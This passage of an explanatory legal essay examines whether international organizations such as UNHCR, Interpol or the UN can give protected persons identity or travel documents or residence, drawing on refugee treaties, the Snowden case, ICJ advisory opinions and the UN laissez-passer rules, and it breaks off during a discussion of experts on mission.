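# Whether an international organization can give protected persons residence, identity or travel documents

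## What does a person who has lost a state's protection need, and who provides it?

An international organization, such as the United Nations, is a body that states create, usually by treaty, to pursue a shared purpose. It has its own legal personality, so it can sign contracts, conclude treaties and bring claims separately from its member states. Some organizations also take responsibility for individual people. The UN General Assembly set up the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR) in 1950 to protect refugees, international criminal courts protect witnesses, and an inspectorate that checks whether states comply with a treaty may have some duty to people who report violations to it. Here, "protected person" means anyone whom an organization has undertaken to keep safe.

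Protecting someone is fairly straightforward while they have a state behind them, but harder once they have lost that state's protection or fear the state itself. Whether an organization can give such a person identity papers, travel papers or somewhere to live depends on which of these is meant. People tend to treat them as one thing because nationality provides them together. A passport identifies its holder, lets them cross borders and is evidence that a particular state will take them back. The nationality behind it carries the right to live in that state and the right to work there. Without the state, the person has to meet these five needs separately, and no single provider covers them all.

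### The five needs

Proof of identity normally starts in a state's registers. A birth certificate leads to an identity card or a passport, and each later paper rests on an earlier one. People who flee often have no such papers. In a brief to a Norwegian appeals court, UNHCR (2016) noted that over 94 per cent of those who applied for protection in Norway between 2007 and 2011 could not present identity documents. Article 27 of the 1951 Refugee Convention, the main treaty on refugees, requires a country to issue identity papers to any refugee on its territory who has no valid travel document. The drafters meant this to include refugees who were there unlawfully. One delegate explained that a person without papers was "a pariah subject to arrest for that reason alone".

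An identity paper of this kind settles little about the holder's status. In the drafting debates, the French delegate called it a temporary certificate that did not even prejudge whether the holder was a refugee, and the state that issues it may still expel a holder who is there illegally. Refugees also need lesser certificates, such as those of birth or marriage. Under Article 25, the host country must arrange for these to be issued by its own authorities "or by an international authority", and officials must accept them as true unless someone proves them wrong. The treaty therefore allows an organization to certify facts about a person, provided that a state arranges it.

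A travel document is a paper that border authorities accept in place of a passport, which the state of nationality normally issues. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, concluded in 1999 that the right to leave a country must include the right to the documents needed to leave, because a state that refuses a passport to a national abroad may prevent that person from leaving the country they are in. For refugees, the state where they are lawfully staying must issue the travel document. It may refuse only for "compelling reasons of national security or public order", and the refugee does not have to justify the trip.

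Between the two world wars, the Nansen passport served refugees as both an identity paper and a travel document. According to UNHCR, the drafters of the 1951 Convention separated the two, partly because they wanted some discretion to refuse travel documents on security grounds. A refugee who was refused a travel document would still have an identity paper.

Governments, not UNHCR, issue refugees' travel documents. In its *Guide for Issuing Machine Readable Convention Travel Documents for Refugees* (2017), UNHCR describes itself as having "no direct role" in the process beyond supervising how states apply the treaty. It used to supply governments with blank booklets to fill in and issue. Those booklets cannot meet the modern standard for machine-readable documents, so UNHCR now wants governments to produce their own.

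The party that issues a travel document is different from the party that decides whether to honour it. A booklet works as a travel document only if the officer at the border accepts it, which is called recognition. States that have joined the 1951 Convention have promised to recognize the refugee travel documents that other member states issue under it. A document from any other source works only where states have separately promised to recognize it or choose to accept it.

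Even a document that every state recognizes does not oblige any state to admit the holder. The destination state gives permission to enter, through a visa or a decision at the border. Human rights law contains a right to leave any country but no general right to enter a foreign one. The European Court of Human Rights reflected both points in a case against Croatia, where it described a right to leave for a country of one's choice "to which he may be admitted". The main limit on a state's freedom to refuse entry is the rule against sending refugees back to a place where they face persecution. That rule can stop a removal, but it does not entitle a refugee to choose a country and fly there, and a traveller without permission to enter usually gets no further than the check-in desk or the airport.

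A right of return is a state's promise to take the holder back. States owe this to their own nationals, and a state that issues a Convention travel document to a refugee makes a similar promise for as long as the document is valid. A consular officer who gives someone a three-week visa wants to know where that person will go afterwards, because a visitor whom no country has promised to readmit may end up staying permanently. UNHCR's experience, as AALCO (the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization) recorded it, supports this. Attempts to settle refugees who had found no country of asylum "frequently have little chance of success" unless some country is willing to give them temporary shelter and a travel document.

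The last need is a right to live and work somewhere. Without it, a person may be safe from deportation but have no lawful way to earn a living. A state grants this right too, usually as a residence permit, and practice varies widely. According to the survey of national laws in *The 1951 Convention relating to the Status of Refugees and the Obligations* (Goodwin-Gill, 2000), France gave recognized refugees a renewable ten-year card, while Switzerland gave people granted asylum the right to stay in the canton where they were lawfully living.

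Several thousand people in Canada were in roughly this position in the 1990s, and Goodwin-Gill examined their situation at UNHCR's request. From 1993 Canadian law barred officers from granting permanent residence to a recognized refugee without a passport, a travel document or a "satisfactory identity document". By 1997 the government estimated that Canada had about 7,500 recognized refugees from Somalia and Afghanistan. Just under half had not applied for permanent residence, and most of the others could not complete the process because they could not get the required documents. They had a right not to be sent back to the country where they feared persecution, but no right to return to Canada if they left, and they needed separate authorization to take a job.

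Some Afghans did get passports from their embassy and consulates in the United States. Canada doubted those too, because Afghan officials had issued them based on documents from Canada. All this happened in a rich country with a well-regarded asylum system, to people whose claims it had already accepted. Protection from removal evidently does not guarantee the other things such people need.

### Why an organization has no territory and no nationals

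States give the organizations they set up what their tasks require, which does not normally include land. Governments control or claim nearly all land, so an organization has to put its offices in some country, called its host state. The organization and the host state conclude a headquarters agreement, a treaty that fixes the status of the premises, the staff and visitors. The United Nations and the United States concluded theirs in June 1947 for the headquarters in New York. The site remained American territory, and anyone who leaves it for the rest of Manhattan is subject to American immigration law.

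States grant organizations privileges and immunities, which are exemptions from national law, so that a host government cannot obstruct their work by arresting staff or seizing files. Police may not enter UN premises without consent, and national courts may not try UN officials for acts done as part of their job. A general convention of February 1946 sets out the UN's basic exemptions. Organizations are careful to preserve them. UNHCR's brief to the Norwegian court only offered legal advice, but it still included a statement that it waived none of UNHCR's exemptions.

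These exemptions exist so that the organization can function. They apply mainly to its own personnel and do not automatically cover protected persons. The same is true of the laissez-passer, the travel document that the UN issues to its officials. A refugee or a witness is not normally an official, and does not become one by being in an organization's care.

Nationality is a legal tie between a person and a state, and each state decides under its own law who has it. A state has duties to its nationals, above all to let them into the country, and that duty makes sense only for a body that has a country. An international organization such as the United Nations has member states and employees but no nationals, and its employees keep whatever nationality they had before they joined. The UN has occasionally administered a territory temporarily, as it did in Kosovo from 1999, but it acted in place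 of a government there and did not make the inhabitants UN nationals.

### Edward Snowden, 2013

Snowden, an American who had worked as a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked details of its surveillance programs. On 23 June 2013 he flew from Hong Kong to Moscow, where he was to change planes for Latin America. The US government had revoked his passport and demanded his extradition. Russian authorities kept him in the transit zone of Sheremetyevo airport for 39 days.

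He did have somewhere to go, at least on paper. According to DW's *Temporary asylum for Snowden* (2013), Bolivia and Nicaragua were among the states that had already granted him asylum. Yet he could not leave the airport, as City A.M. reported in *US spy fugitive Snowden may have been granted temporary asylum in Russia*. An offer from La Paz is of limited use to a man in Moscow with no valid passport and other countries in between. (When the Bolivian president flew home from Moscow in early July, after hinting that he might take Snowden in, his plane ended up in Vienna. Bolivia blamed France, Spain and Italy for closing their airspace to it.)

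The United States also wrote to governments that might have let Snowden in. Peters & Peters' *MPs vote in favour of giving Snowden asylum in the EU* (2015) has the text of one request, in which the US embassy in Oslo asked Norway to return him "by way of denial of entry, deportation, expulsion or other legal means".

He lacked a usable travel document, permission to enter a country that he could physically reach, and a right to stay there. He hardly needed proof of identity, because news coverage had made his face widely known. He also had a country that would take him back, since the United States wanted to try him. But the Human Rights Committee had said in its 1999 comment that a state cannot justify refusing a passport by arguing that its national could still come home without one. This does not settle whether the revocation was lawful, because the Covenant lets states restrict the right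 to leave on grounds such as national security.

On 1 August Russia's migration service supplied the last two by granting Snowden temporary asylum. His lawyer showed the press the certificate, which was valid for up to a year and renewable. Nechepurenko (2013), in *Snowden Granted Asylum, Offered Job*, noted that it looked much like a Russian passport. "They are what he needs to leave the transit zone," the lawyer said of the papers, as Radia and Bruce (2013) reported in *NSA Leaker Edward Snowden Thanks Russia for Asylum*. The papers worked because the state that issued them also controlled the exit from the transit zone, not because they resembled a passport. A year later Russia gave him a three-year residence permit. His lawyer announced that he could now travel abroad too, according to *Russia grants Snowden three-year residency permit* (2014), though he still needed another country to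 let him in.

In October 2015 the European Parliament, the elected assembly of the European Union, took up Snowden's case in a resolution on mass surveillance, which it adopted by 342 votes to 274. It decided by only 285 votes to 281 to include a passage on him (European Parliament, 2015). The passage called on EU member states to drop any criminal charges against Snowden and grant him protection, and so prevent his extradition or rendition. The Parliament had to address the states because it could not grant asylum itself.

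The resolution was not binding. A spokesperson for the Parliament called it a "political statement" in The Intercept's *European Parliament says Snowden should be welcomed in Europe* (2015). The Intercept also described the Parliament's role in the EU as merely advisory, which is a fair description of its role in a resolution of this sort but not of its role in general, since it shares in making EU law. Snowden's European lawyer, Kaleck (2015), in *How Europe can blaze a trail*, called the vote a major step but conceded that it had no binding power.

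Non-binding votes give the Parliament political leverage, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Mapping the European Parliament's powers in different areas* (2024), which cites the choice of the first European Chief Prosecutor in 2019. But that was an appointment within the EU's own institutions, and influencing it is different from influencing how 28 governments control their borders. Snowden stayed in Russia, which gave him permanent residence in 2020 and citizenship in 2022.

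In July 2013, an organization that wanted to do more for him than pass a resolution could have certified his identity, though nobody doubted it. Perhaps it could also have printed him a travel document, but the Russian border guards, an airline and a government in Latin America would each have had to decide whether to accept it. The organization had no country of its own, so it could not have admitted him or promised to readmit him. Most people who need protection are not famous, and a credible certificate of identity may help them a great deal. For them as for him, the question is which of the five needs an organization can meet alone and which it can meet only by first persuading a state.

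## Where would an organization get the power to issue documents?

Two of the five needs, proof of identity and a travel document, can be met with documents, so an organization has the best chance of meeting those by itself. It first needs the legal power to issue them. A state needs no special authority to issue passports, because under international law a state may generally act unless a rule forbids it, but an organization has only the powers its member states gave it.

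### Express and implied powers

Member states usually write an organization's powers into its founding treaty, and lawyers call these express powers. The constitution of the World Health Organization, for instance, lists its functions in 22 subparagraphs. States can also add a power in a later treaty. The UN Charter does not mention travel documents, but Article VII of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations lets the UN issue its officials a travel document called a laissez-passer.

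An organization may also have implied powers, which its founding treaty does not state but which it needs to do its work. The leading authority is *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main judicial body. An advisory opinion is a non-binding answer to a legal question from another UN body. In September 1948, members of a militant group murdered Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, in Jerusalem. The General Assembly then asked the Court whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for an injury to one of its agents, both for its own losses and for those of the victim or the victim's family.

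The Charter did not settle whether the UN was a legal person that could bring claims. The judges inferred that it was, based on the organs and tasks states had given it and the members' duty to assist it. They agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses. They reasoned that it could hardly do its work if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together.

A UN claim for the victim's losses was harder to justify, because a person's own state traditionally makes such claims and the Charter gave the UN no express power to make them. The Court held by eleven votes to four that the UN could make this claim too. It reasoned that the UN must have the powers "essential to the performance of its duties", even where the Charter does not mention them. The UN sends agents on dangerous missions, and they will work properly only if they can count on its protection. An agent who had to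 rely on their own government for protection might not stay independent of it. The Court called the resulting power functional protection and allowed the UN to use it even against the agent's own state.

The Court based its conclusion on the needs of the job and rejected as strained the comparison between UN staff and nationals of a state. Green Hackworth, a dissenting judge, wanted a stricter test, under which an organization has an implied power only if it needs that power to exercise one that the treaty expressly grants. The Court repeated the majority's looser test in 1996, and an organization would have to rely on that test to justify issuing papers to outsiders.

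### The limit of purpose

The 1996 case shows the limits of the test. In 1993 the WHO's assembly of member states asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court decided by eleven votes to three that it could not answer, according to the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*. A specialized agency such as the WHO may ask the Court only about questions that arise within the scope of its activities, and the Court found that this question fell outside the WHO's.

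In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, and even take preventive measures. But it reasoned that those effects are the same whether or not the use of the weapon was lawful, so the WHO could do all its work without settling that question. The Court also noted that disarmament and the use of force belonged to other parts of the UN system.

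This rests on what the Court called the "principle of speciality". States create an organization for certain common purposes, and its powers extend only as far as those purposes require. Within those purposes, its powers can be broad. The Court quoted its predecessor's opinion that the commission managing navigation on the Danube could exercise its functions "to their full extent" unless its statute restricted them.

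The WHO's supporters also argued that the request was valid because the assembly had passed it by the required majority. The Court replied that correct procedure cannot make up for a lack of power. This matters for travel documents because an organization's members might well vote to issue them without checking whether the founding treaty allows it. The organization's settled practice can help establish that power, since the Court uses practice to interpret founding treaties. But the Court found no relevant practice at the WHO, and it would not count the disputed resolution itself, which some members had opposed.

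Under these rules, most cases depend on how closely the document is tied to the organization's job. UNHCR exists to protect refugees and can hardly do so without recording who they are. A criminal tribunal that cannot hear a witness who doesn't cross a border also has a good case for providing some kind of document. A fisheries commission would have a very weak case for giving passports to dissidents. An inspectorate that receives reports of treaty violations falls in between, and the strength of its case would depend on how much its work relied on people being willing to come forward.

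### Does functional protection cover outsiders who help?

The International Court of Justice's 1949 opinion was about "agents", a word the Court used broadly. An agent is anyone whom a UN organ has charged with carrying out one of its functions, or with helping to do so, even if that person is not a paid official or a permanent employee. The Court summed this up as "any person through whom [the UN] acts".

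Some informants would meet this definition. If inspectors ask an engineer to guide them around a site or copy a maintenance log, the engineer is arguably helping to carry out the inspection at the organization's request. Someone who brings documents unprompted would not meet it, because the organization gave them no task. The organization might appoint that person afterwards, but the Court was considering injuries that agents suffer while performing their duties, so a later appointment would not obviously cover retaliation for an earlier act.

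Even if reporters are not agents, the reasons for protecting agents might apply to them. The Court said that agents need to know the UN will protect them, especially if they are stateless. A reporter who fears their own government is in a similar position. There is also a practical argument from necessity, since people will probably stop giving information to an inspectorate if its informants are imprisoned.

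The Court's reasoning is hard to extend in this way. The Court was partly trying to keep the UN's own work independent of national governments, and a reporter does not do the UN's work. It also tied the power to a state's breach of an obligation to the UN, and excluded injuries that breached only the state's general duties towards foreigners. UN members had promised to assist the organization and its agents. Unless states have made a similar promise not to punish people who talk to inspectors, the inspectorate has no breach to complain about.

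The last difficulty is that the Court gave the UN only a right to claim compensation after an injury, which it described as a "limited protection". A successful claim does not allow anyone to cross a border, and the Court did not consider whether the UN could issue documents to people before they were injured.

So functional protection does not currently cover most reporters. The broader test of necessity may still support some help for them, but an organization that relied on it would risk objections from its members. Drafters who want a new organization to protect reporters would do better to give it that power expressly and have the member states promise not to retaliate.

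### May an organization print the document?

Suppose an organization has established that helping a certain person falls within its purpose. What its document is worth then follows from a short argument:

1. An organization may print a document for a person whom it has the power to protect.
2. A state has to accept that document only if it has agreed to.
3. The document is therefore worth what states have promised.

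An organization can print a document even if it lacks the power to issue one, though its members can object and other states can ignore the document. The organization can certify facts that it knows, such as the holder's name and appearance and the fact that the holder is under its care, but it cannot give the holder a nationality or a right of return.

There is no technical obstacle either. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the worldwide passport standard, Doc 9303, *Machine Readable Travel Documents*. It specifies the machine-readable zone, the lines of capitals and chevrons on a passport's data page. Border computers read a three-letter code there for the issuer and another for the holder's nationality. Most codes stand for countries, but Part 3 of the standard also lists many for organizations. These include UNO for the United Nations, UNA for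 a UN specialized agency, XPO for Interpol, XCE for the Council of Europe, XBA for the African Development Bank and XMP for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Mediterranean.

Most of these codes are for organizations and their own officials or emissaries. One exception is UNK, which ICAO reserved for residents of Kosovo who received travel documents from the UN mission there. The format also accommodates holders without a nationality: XXA is for a stateless person, XXB for a refugee under the 1951 Convention, XXC for any other refugee, and XXX for someone whose nationality is unspecified.

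Modern passports also contain a chip. The issuer digitally signs the data on it, and a border computer checks the signature against the issuer's certificates to see whether anyone has altered the data. Running this system securely is demanding, but the issuer does not need territory to do it. The check establishes only that the document is genuine.

Getting a code may be less of a formality than the list suggests. ICAO's working paper *Issuance of Three-letter Codes to Intergovernmental International Organizations* (2011) reports that several bodies had asked for codes to use on staff travel documents and that some of them had a doubtful right to issue any. The agency's secretariat proposed giving codes only to organizations whose founding treaties or related protocols expressly provide for travel documents, and whose member states already accept those documents or have consented to do so.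 Under that rule, member states would have to recognize the documents before the organization got a code, so the code would not help it win that recognition. The secretariat admitted, though, that a body without a code could still print its documents, which would simply not comply with the standard.

### Must a state accept it?

A state arguably has to accept an organization's document only if it has agreed to do so. Each state controls entry to its own territory, and a treaty creates duties only for states that have consented to it. The organization issues the document alone, so issuing it cannot create a duty for anyone else. This basic argument can be challenged in several ways.

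The power might come from member states' general promise to cooperate with the organization, but that promise is probably not enough. Article 2 of the Charter requires UN members to give the organization "every assistance" in its actions, and the Court stressed this duty in 1949. A member that turned away the holder of a UN document might seem to be breaking it. But states wrote a specific duty to accept the laissez-passer into the 1946 convention, which they would not have needed to do if the general duty were enough.

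The Court held unanimously that the UN could bring a claim for its own losses even against a non-member state. It reasoned that fifty states, "representing the vast majority of the members of the international community", had been able to create a legal person whose existence others could not deny. But the Court assumed that the non-member was already responsible for the injury and asked only whether the UN could bring the claim. A non-member therefore has to accept that the UN exists as a legal person, but this does not oblige it to honour UN documents at its border.

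Almost every state now belongs to the UN, so the point matters more for smaller bodies. An inspectorate with 40 member states would have about 150 states outside it, so it could not simply rely on an argument that depends on the vast majority of states being members.

Non-members can still choose to accept an organization's documents. In June 2026 Armenia's government decided that holders of UN and EU laissez-passers could stay without a visa for up to 180 days a year, as PanARMENIAN.Net reported in *Government eases entry rules for officials*. Armenia is not in the EU, so it had no membership duty to accept EU laissez-passers.

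The most serious challenge comes from the UN Security Council. The UN Charter requires members to carry out the Council's decisions, including those they opposed. The Council could require them all to accept a certain travel document if it linked the measure to a threat to international peace. In 1968 it gave the opposite kind of order, requiring members to refuse entry, with a humanitarian exception, to people travelling on passports from Southern Rhodesia, where a white minority government had illegally declared independence.

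Such a decision by the Security Council would bind even a state that had never agreed to the particular document. The duty would still rest on consent, because the state agreed to obey the Council when it accepted the Charter. For a protected person, the bigger obstacle is political. A decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, so a reporter who had fled one of those five could expect little help from the Council. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but on a matter like this the Assembly can only make recommendations.

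A document can be more or less useful than states' promises suggest. A border officer can accept a paper that no state promised to honour, and an asylum official may find it useful as evidence of identity. But recognition does not guarantee a visa, and a promise is of little immediate use to a traveller when the officer at the desk has never seen the booklet before. Even so, an organization can rely only on the promises when it tells someone that it is safe to travel.

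### Interpol's travel document

Interpol, through which national police forces cooperate, has had to get such promises from one government at a time. It wanted its people to reach emergencies without waiting for visas. When Interpol announced its first passports in 2009, its secretary general said their effectiveness would depend on how many countries waived visa requirements for holders.

The legal basis for Interpol's travel document was weak. In a resolution on the document, Interpol (2010) cited Article 31 of its constitution, under which members should do all they can to cooperate, as far as their national laws allow. That article does not mention travel documents, and its reference to national law leaves each country free to keep its own entry rules. According to a leaflet reposted by nonews.co (2016), the aim was for all 188 of Interpol's members at the time to recognize a special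 visa status.

Early on, only five countries had agreed to recognize Interpol's document, according to SecureIDNews' *INTERPOL converges travel and employee IDs*: Brazil, Egypt, Pakistan, Senegal and Swaziland. Interpol had issued about 600 of the documents at that point. Its assembly had endorsed the document but could not make members accept it. Two years after its first resolution, Interpol (2012) was still calling on the members that had not recognized the document to commit to doing so.

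A current total is hard to establish. The Council of the EU's register entry for the Interpol passport, *XPO-TS-02001*, mentions visa facilitation agreements with "many third countries" but gives no number.

Interpol has more recently sought a common set of promises for its staff, having previously relied on separate agreements with individual countries, as its *Privileges and Immunities* explains. In November 2025 its General Assembly adopted a general agreement to replace them, but could only ask members "to consider signing and ratifying" it, according to the resolution quoted in Red Notice Monitor's *At 2025 General Assembly INTERPOL releases four approved resolutions*. Eleven countries signed at the meeting, and Andorra and Spain have signed since, bringing the total to 13. This total counts countries that signed the agreement, not countries that accept the travel document.

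Even in force, the agreement would not oblige any state to accept Interpol's own travel document. Its text, which the Dutch government published in the Tractatenblad as *Algemene Overeenkomst betreffende de privileges en immuniteiten van de Internationale Politie Organisatie* (2026), exempts officials from immigration restrictions and requires states to process their visa applications quickly. The agreement needs five ratifications to enter into force, states may attach reservations when they ratify, and any state can leave on six months' notice.

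The Interpol passport is for police officers and officials, who have countries of their own and whom governments have good reason to admit. According to the Council of the EU, holders usually carry it with a valid national travel document, so a state that accepts it runs little risk of having to keep the visitor. A protected person may have no national passport to carry with the organization's document.

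## What is the United Nations laissez-passer, and could a protected person hold one?

The United Nations laissez-passer has the kind of state backing that Interpol has struggled to get. More than 70,000 of the booklets were in circulation in late 2004, according to *Review of the Management of the United Nations Laissez-Passer*, a report for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit by Münch, Tang and Wynes (2005).

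A protected person cannot normally hold a UN laissez-passer, because states have promised to accept it only from officials. However, the UN gives other papers to people who travel on its business without being staff, and an organization could also try to hire the protected person.

### What the 1946 convention promises

Article VII of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (United Nations, 1946) sets out the rules for the laissez-passer. Section 24 allows the UN to issue laissez-passers to "its officials" and requires member states to accept them as valid travel documents. Section 27 gives the most senior officials the same travel facilities as diplomats, and section 28 allows other UN agencies to join the scheme.

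Under section 25, a state may still require a visa, but it must process the application as quickly as possible if the laissez-passer holder also has a certificate that the trip is on UN business. The section does not oblige the state to grant the visa. Officials can also rely on section 18, which exempts them, their spouses and their dependent relatives from immigration restrictions. This exemption is hard to reconcile with section 25, but together the two provisions give an official a much better claim to enter a country for work than an ordinary traveller has.

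Whether a protected person could benefit depends on who counts as an official. Under section 17, the Secretary-General specifies the categories of officials, submits them to the General Assembly and then communicates them to governments. In December 1946 the Assembly approved a rule that covers all UN staff except people hired locally and paid by the hour. To add protected persons, the Secretary-General would have to submit the new category to the Assembly, and would have trouble explaining why people who do no work for the UN should count as its officials.

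Section 24 permits the UN to give the document to officials and arguably does not forbid giving it to anybody else. The UN's implied powers might support some document for outsiders, but members would not have promised to recognize it, which would leave the UN in Interpol's position.

Even for officials, the promised treatment depends on border guards knowing about it. In November 2011 the UN's Legal Counsel, its chief lawyer, complained to a member state about the treatment of six officials who had been crossing the country by road on UN business. Border guards had taken the officials' fingerprints and iris scans even though the officials had shown their laissez-passers. When the officials protested, the guards told them that they were not accredited diplomats in that country and so had no right to UN privileges. The state had joined the convention without any relevant reservation. The United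 Nations (2015) later published the complaint without naming the countries.

The Legal Counsel objected that fingerprinting counts as alien registration, from which officials are exempt, and reminded the state of its duty to accept the document. She did not claim that the guards had turned anyone back. At that point she could only ask the state's ambassador to inform the right authorities. UN staff on a work trip can put up with being fingerprinted, but a person in hiding may not be able to. Fingerprints can link someone who travels under a new name to the old one, and a letter sent afterwards does not undo that.

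### How the UN decides who gets one

The detailed rules are in a procedure that the United Nations (2021) issued in April 2021 and amended that December. UNDP (2023), the UN's development agency, records in its policy history that the procedure replaced a 2012 guide. UNDP has since updated its own travel policy to match the procedure, according to its *Administrative Services*.

Under the procedure, an official is someone who has a letter of appointment under the staff rules or whom the Secretary-General has otherwise identified as an official under section 17. A request for anyone else "cannot be granted". The UN reasons that treaties define who is eligible, so its administrators have no discretion. Goodwill ambassadors, consultants, contractors, interns and UN Volunteers are all ineligible, even those who do a great deal of work for the organization.

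Practice used to be slightly less strict. Münch and colleagues reported in 2005 that agreements with some host countries had given UN Volunteers a status similar to that of officials, and that these volunteers had received laissez-passers. This suggests that a state can agree to widen the group of eligible people, at least for those who work for the UN. The 2021 procedure contains no such exception for volunteers.

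The document is also only for official travel, which means trips that the organization pays for or authorizes. Holders should not use it for holidays or to open a bank account. A residence visa goes in the national passport unless the host country requires otherwise. The laissez-passer does not replace that passport, and staff have to carry valid versions of both.

An applicant for a laissez-passer submits a copy of the data page of their national passport. The details in the two documents must be consistent, and so must any other papers that show the applicant's identity, job or travel plans. If the passport's printed details differ from its machine-readable lines, the UN uses the machine-readable version. The issuing office may reject an application because of a mismatch.

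These checks matter because electronic travel documents have become so hard to forge that criminals now tend to apply through the normal channels and lie about who they are. The UN has therefore copied the states with the strictest passport offices and tried to keep exceptions to a minimum. It says that the number of states granting holders visa-free entry on official trips rose by over 60 per cent between 2012 and 2021, largely because of the quality of the booklet and of the process behind it. If the UN began to issue laissez-passers to people whose identity it could not check, or whom no state would take back, some of those states might require visas again, which would make travel harder for tens of thousands of staff.

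### What if the person has no passport, or needs a new identity?

The UN's procedure requires applicants to submit a copy of their passport, which someone without a passport cannot do. This rule is not in the convention, and Section 24 requires states to accept the laissez-passer as a valid travel document without making this conditional on a passport. The Under-Secretary-General for Operational Support may grant exceptions to the procedure as long as they do not violate the treaties. A genuine official whose government has cancelled their passport could therefore ask for an exception, but a protected person who is not an official could not, because the convention itself limits the document to officials.

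The staff manual *United Nations Laissez-Passer (UNLP)* notes that some countries require a visa from holders of certain nationalities, so even with an exception, an official may face questions about a nationality they can no longer prove. Article VII also does not commit any state to readmit the holder after a trip.

A laissez-passer may also come too late for a person who needs to escape. According to the same manual, new staff normally receive their first one after they arrive at the place where they will work, although the UN can make exceptions where travelling on a national passport would cause undue hardship or long delays. Without an exception, the person would have to make the first journey on some other document.

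Issuing a laissez-passer under a new identity is even harder. A witness who moves abroad under a new name needs papers that do not match the old ones, and the UN's checks are meant to catch such mismatches. The procedure has no provision for aliases. It lets the issuing office choose the details that carry the least risk for the holder, but only if the person's passport does not meet international standards. The UN could issue a laissez-passer in the new name if a state had first given the official a passport in that name, but the state would then have already done the difficult work of establishing the new identity.

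### The certificates for people who are not staff

Section 26 of the convention comes closest to covering outsiders. It gives fast visa processing and similar travel facilities to "experts and other persons" who have a certificate that they are travelling on UN business. The convention does not define "other persons". If UN investigators invited a reporter to their headquarters for an interview, the UN could reasonably call the trip UN business, because the interview would be part of its investigation. It would be much harder to call a trip UN business if its only purpose was the reporter's safety.

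The UN issues the United Nations certificate for this purpose. It shows that the holder is travelling on official business, but the procedure states that it "is not a legal travel document". UNDP's *UN Travel Documents and National Passport* describes the privileges that come with it as limited. The convention supports this reading, because section 26 extends only the facilities in section 25, not the duty in section 24 to accept the document at the border.

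Applicants for a certificate need a valid national passport and proof of eligibility, such as a service agreement or an appointment letter. The certificate cannot outlast the passport. It may therefore help a reporter who still has a usable passport and needs a visa quickly, but it cannot help one whose government has taken the passport away.

The family certificate identifies an official's spouse or dependent child up to the age of 21. The UN issues it when the lack of a UN paper could restrict the family member's movement on a trip the organization pays for. The official must hold a valid laissez-passer and explain the hardship in writing, and the family member must carry a passport as well as the certificate. The certificate is not an official travel document either.

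Some countries have nevertheless preferred to put a visa in the family certificate rather than the passport, for instance when they had no diplomatic relations with the country that issued the passport. But in these cases the country issuing the visa had already decided to admit the traveller, who also had a passport.

### How other agencies obtain the laissez-passer

Several bodies that are not part of the UN itself also use the laissez-passer. A 1947 convention extends it to officials of the specialized agencies, which are separate organizations, such as the World Health Organization, that have agreements with the UN. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is not a specialized agency and relies instead on similar provisions in a 1959 agreement on privileges and immunities.

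Münch and colleagues found that staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and of the body preparing to verify the nuclear test ban instead received laissez-passers under relationship agreements, which set out how each body works with the UN. Such an agreement does not itself bind states, so the 2021 procedure also refers to the treaty or other multilateral instrument in which states grant the body its privileges. These officials' laissez-passers may contain an insert that names their employer and the source of their privileges.

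In practice, the UN controls the issuing of laissez-passers. Each body sends its applications through one central office, and the UN's offices in New York and Geneva issue the documents. The UN may stop issuing laissez-passers to a body that does not try hard enough to recover them from departing staff. An agency that certified informants as officials would therefore put its own inspectors' documents at risk.

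The International Labour Organization (ILO) used to be an exception, issuing laissez-passers itself under a 1950 agreement. In 2005 Münch and colleagues found no good reason for this arrangement and recommended that the ILO hand the task to the UN. By 2021 the ILO was on the UN's list of bodies that apply through Geneva, along with the IAEA, the OPCW and the International Criminal Court.

A new inspectorate could probably obtain laissez-passers for its inspectors through one of these arrangements, but none of them covers the people who give inspectors information.

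### Could an organization hire the reporter?

The most direct workaround is to hire the reporter, because a letter of appointment makes an outsider an official. In principle, the new official can then apply for a laissez-passer, and the exemption from immigration restrictions also covers a spouse and dependants. A genuine job offer is plausible, because an engineer who noticed a treaty violation might make a good inspector.

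The UN would have to hire the protected person for a real job. The UN Charter makes efficiency, competence and integrity the main criteria for hiring staff, and section 21 of the 1946 convention commits the UN to helping prevent abuse of its privileges. Member states would have good grounds to object if the UN hired people only so that they could travel.

Employing someone to protect them can also expose them. Under section 17, governments learn the names of officials from time to time, so a member state the person is hiding from could receive their name and learn who their new employer is.

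The immunity is also limited to what officials say, write or do in their official capacity. If a reporter copies confidential files in March and the organization hires the reporter in June, their home state can still charge them, because the copying was not an official act. Some states have also limited their obligations to their own people. By 1989, Canada, Laos, Nepal, Thailand, Turkey and the United States had entered reservations about how parts of the rules on officials apply to their nationals or residents.

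Where immunity does apply, Section 20 grants it "in the interests of the United Nations" and not for the official's personal benefit. The Secretary-General must waive it if it would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. A government cannot have an official handed over simply by filing charges, because the Secretary-General decides whether those conditions are met, and might reasonably conclude that abandoning a reporter would harm the organization by frightening off others. But a reporter who accepted a job for safety would depend on that judgement and could not insist on keeping the immunity.

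### Could it make the reporter an expert on mission?

An expert on mission carries out a task for the UN without being on its staff. They cannot get a laissez-passer, but section 22 of the convention gives them immunity for what they say and do on the mission, and immunity from arrest or detention while it lasts. Ordinary officials do not have that general protection from arrest. Section 22 does not mention any exemption from immigration restrictions, so an expert is less able to travel than an official.

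Two advisory opinions show how this status works when an expert is in conflict with his own government. In August 1985 the UN Sub-Commission on Prevention of Discrimination and Protection of Minorities asked its Romanian member, Dumitru Mazilu, to write a report on human rights and youth. He did not appear at its session in Geneva two years later, and Romania said he had suffered a heart attack. Mazilu wrote to the UN that he was willing to come, but that the authorities were refusing him a travel permit and had forced him to retire from his government posts. He also described strong pressure on himself and his family.

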